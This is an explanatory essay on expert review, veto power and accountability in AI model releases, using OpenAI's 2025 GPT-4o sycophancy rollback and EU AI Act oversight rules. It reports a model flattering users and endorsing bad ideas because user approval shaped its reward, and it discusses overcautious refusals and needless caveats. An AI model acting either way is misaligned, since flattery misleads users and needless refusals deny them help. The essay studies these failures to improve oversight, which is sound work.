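On Thursday, the reviewer blocks the release, because even a rise of 8 points is twice the limit of 4. An executive who still wants to launch has to explain in writing why the model should endorse two and a half times as many bad ideas. User approval is a weak justification now, because users liked the model agreeing with them.

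The whole exercise takes four days, about as long as OpenAI took to release the real update, notice the fault and start withdrawing it.

Stopping the release could still have failed to fix the sycophancy. A team that took the complaint about "tone and style" literally might have tested for exclamation marks, reduced them, and released a calmer model that still flattered users. The testers' conversations are therefore more important than their description of the fault. Short conversations would also miss sycophancy that builds up over hours. OpenAI now runs tests in which a simulated user keeps a difficult conversation going, and it checks every reply instead of only the last.

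### Tracing failures back to the review

When a fault reaches users, the developer should find out which part of the review missed it, because different gaps need different repairs. The GPT-4o update had several:

| What went wrong | In April 2025 | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No test covered the fault | The launch tests did not track sycophancy | Build a test from the failure |
| A measure favoured the fault | Trial users liked the flattering version | Stop counting approval as evidence on that point |
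| Reviewers noticed the fault but didn't name it | The model "felt" off | Ask for examples and test them within days |
| Somebody overruled a clear warning | Possibly, if the employees' account is right | Examine the override and who had the power to make it |

Developers that don't give expert findings the power to stop a release will usually just add a test. OpenAI needed a sycophancy test, but it would not have helped if the people deciding on the launch were free to ignore it.

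The failure should go into the test set, along with variations on it. After a bad answer about simvastatin and clarithromycin, the new tests should include rewordings of the question and other dangerous drug pairs. They should also include acceptable pairs, such as fluvastatin with clarithromycin, or the model may learn to warn about every pair. The developer should keep some of these cases out of training, so that the model can't score well just by memorising answers.

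OpenAI already reuses some failures in this way. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it tested factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported errors in earlier models. These cases are realistic, but experts have to find the errors that users didn't notice.

### What accountability requires

Naming a reviewer on a release achieves little unless that person was able to do the job. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, suggests a good test: whether the person could really have intervened in the situation they faced.

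Reviewers first need enough time to examine the disputed answers. A reviewer who has two hours to decide on a release with 300 disputed answers can spend only 24 seconds on each, and will in practice follow the recommendation in the summary.

The reviewer also needs information, including the failed tests, earlier overrides and a plain account of what changed in training. A reviewer told only that an update "improves personality" has no reason to ask whether users' clicks are now part of the reward.

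Authority means the reviewer can stop the release without having to persuade a meeting first. If the reviewer can only advise, whoever decides should sign for the decision.

Finally, the reviewer needs protection from reprisal. Some of the OpenAI employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs. Talking to journalists is different from blocking a launch, but people who fear for their jobs are unlikely to be bold in either situation. A developer can appoint reviewers for a fixed term, pay them the same whatever they decide, and require someone outside the product team to approve any dismissal. These protections matter most for contractors, whom the developer can drop at any time.

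### What the law asks

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the EU AI Act's human-oversight rule, which requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

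These duties do not apply yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The rules for the listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a law postponing them took effect six days before that date (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

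Even then, Article 14 will not require an expert to approve a release, because it covers oversight of a system in use. It may not cover a general chatbot at all. The high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing credit and robot-assisted surgery. But a chatbot may still be covered, because classification depends on what the system is for and how people use it, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP also reports that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, which would meet none of the requirements in the previous section.

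The law could also put blame in the wrong place. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the developer must help overseers stay aware of over-reliance, but the over-reliance happens in the organisation that uses the system. One cause is the system's design, which the overseer can't change. For example, a hospital pharmacist's software might show a large green tick before the prescription has finished loading. If the pharmacist had completed the training on over-reliance, a dangerous prescription that got through would look like the pharmacist's fault. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to draw on research into how people use AI, and to hold both the developer and the user organisation accountable.

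The record of a release review should show what the reviewer saw, what they asked for and didn't get, what they recommended, and who made the decision. Reviewers should be held responsible for faults they had the time and information to find, but not for faults the developer kept from them or chose to accept.

In the United States, these records may also end up in court. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy. A California court has combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

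Staff will discuss their concerns in writing, as OpenAI's staff did on Slack, even if the developer keeps no formal record. Some developers will decide that keeping no record is safer, but they will then have the warnings on file and no evidence of having taken them seriously.

### What a veto costs

A veto will stop some good updates. Suppose a developer makes 20 updates a year, two of which have a serious fault, and reviewers raise concerns about 75% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. They will raise concerns about roughly five updates a year, and about 70% of these will be false alarms.

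If every concern cancelled an update, the developer would lose 3.6 good updates a year to stop 1.5 bad ones, which few developers would accept. If each concern instead led to a four-day test, releases would be delayed by a total of about 20 days a year, including 14 days for good updates. That delay seems reasonable if it avoids even one public withdrawal. A vague concern should therefore be enough to delay a release, but not to cancel it.

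Delaying a release can also harm users, because they are left with the current model. If that model gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day, and the new one would give 600 of the same kind plus 50 of a new kind, a week's delay leads to 2,450 extra dangerous answers. The delay is still right if the new kind is much more serious, but the reviewer should have to make that comparison.

Monitoring after release works well for faults that software can count within days. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Monitoring is a poor substitute for expert review before release when the harm is muscle damage that appears weeks later, or a dependence on the chatbot that users enjoy.

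The least visible drawback is excessive caution. A reviewer who approves a harmful answer may face an inquiry, while one who blocks a useful answer will probably never hear about it. Reviewers can therefore best protect themselves by demanding more warnings and refusals, even though that isn't the safest policy for users. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant partly to remove unnecessary caveats and dead ends.

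A model can be more cautious without refusing more often. OpenAI used to train models either to help fully or to refuse. With GPT-5, it began training them to give as much help as they safely could, and it reports that this made answers both safer and more helpful. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes giving the model short notes about earlier signs of danger, for use only in serious cases. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the notes. Although user preference was a bad guide in April 2025, it is useful here because the question is whether the extra caution annoys people who don't need it.

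The criteria for blocking a release should cover useless answers as well as dangerous ones. A user who asks about taking simvastatin with clarithromycin and is told only to "consult a healthcare professional" may take both tablets while waiting for the pharmacy to open, so reviewers should fail that answer too.
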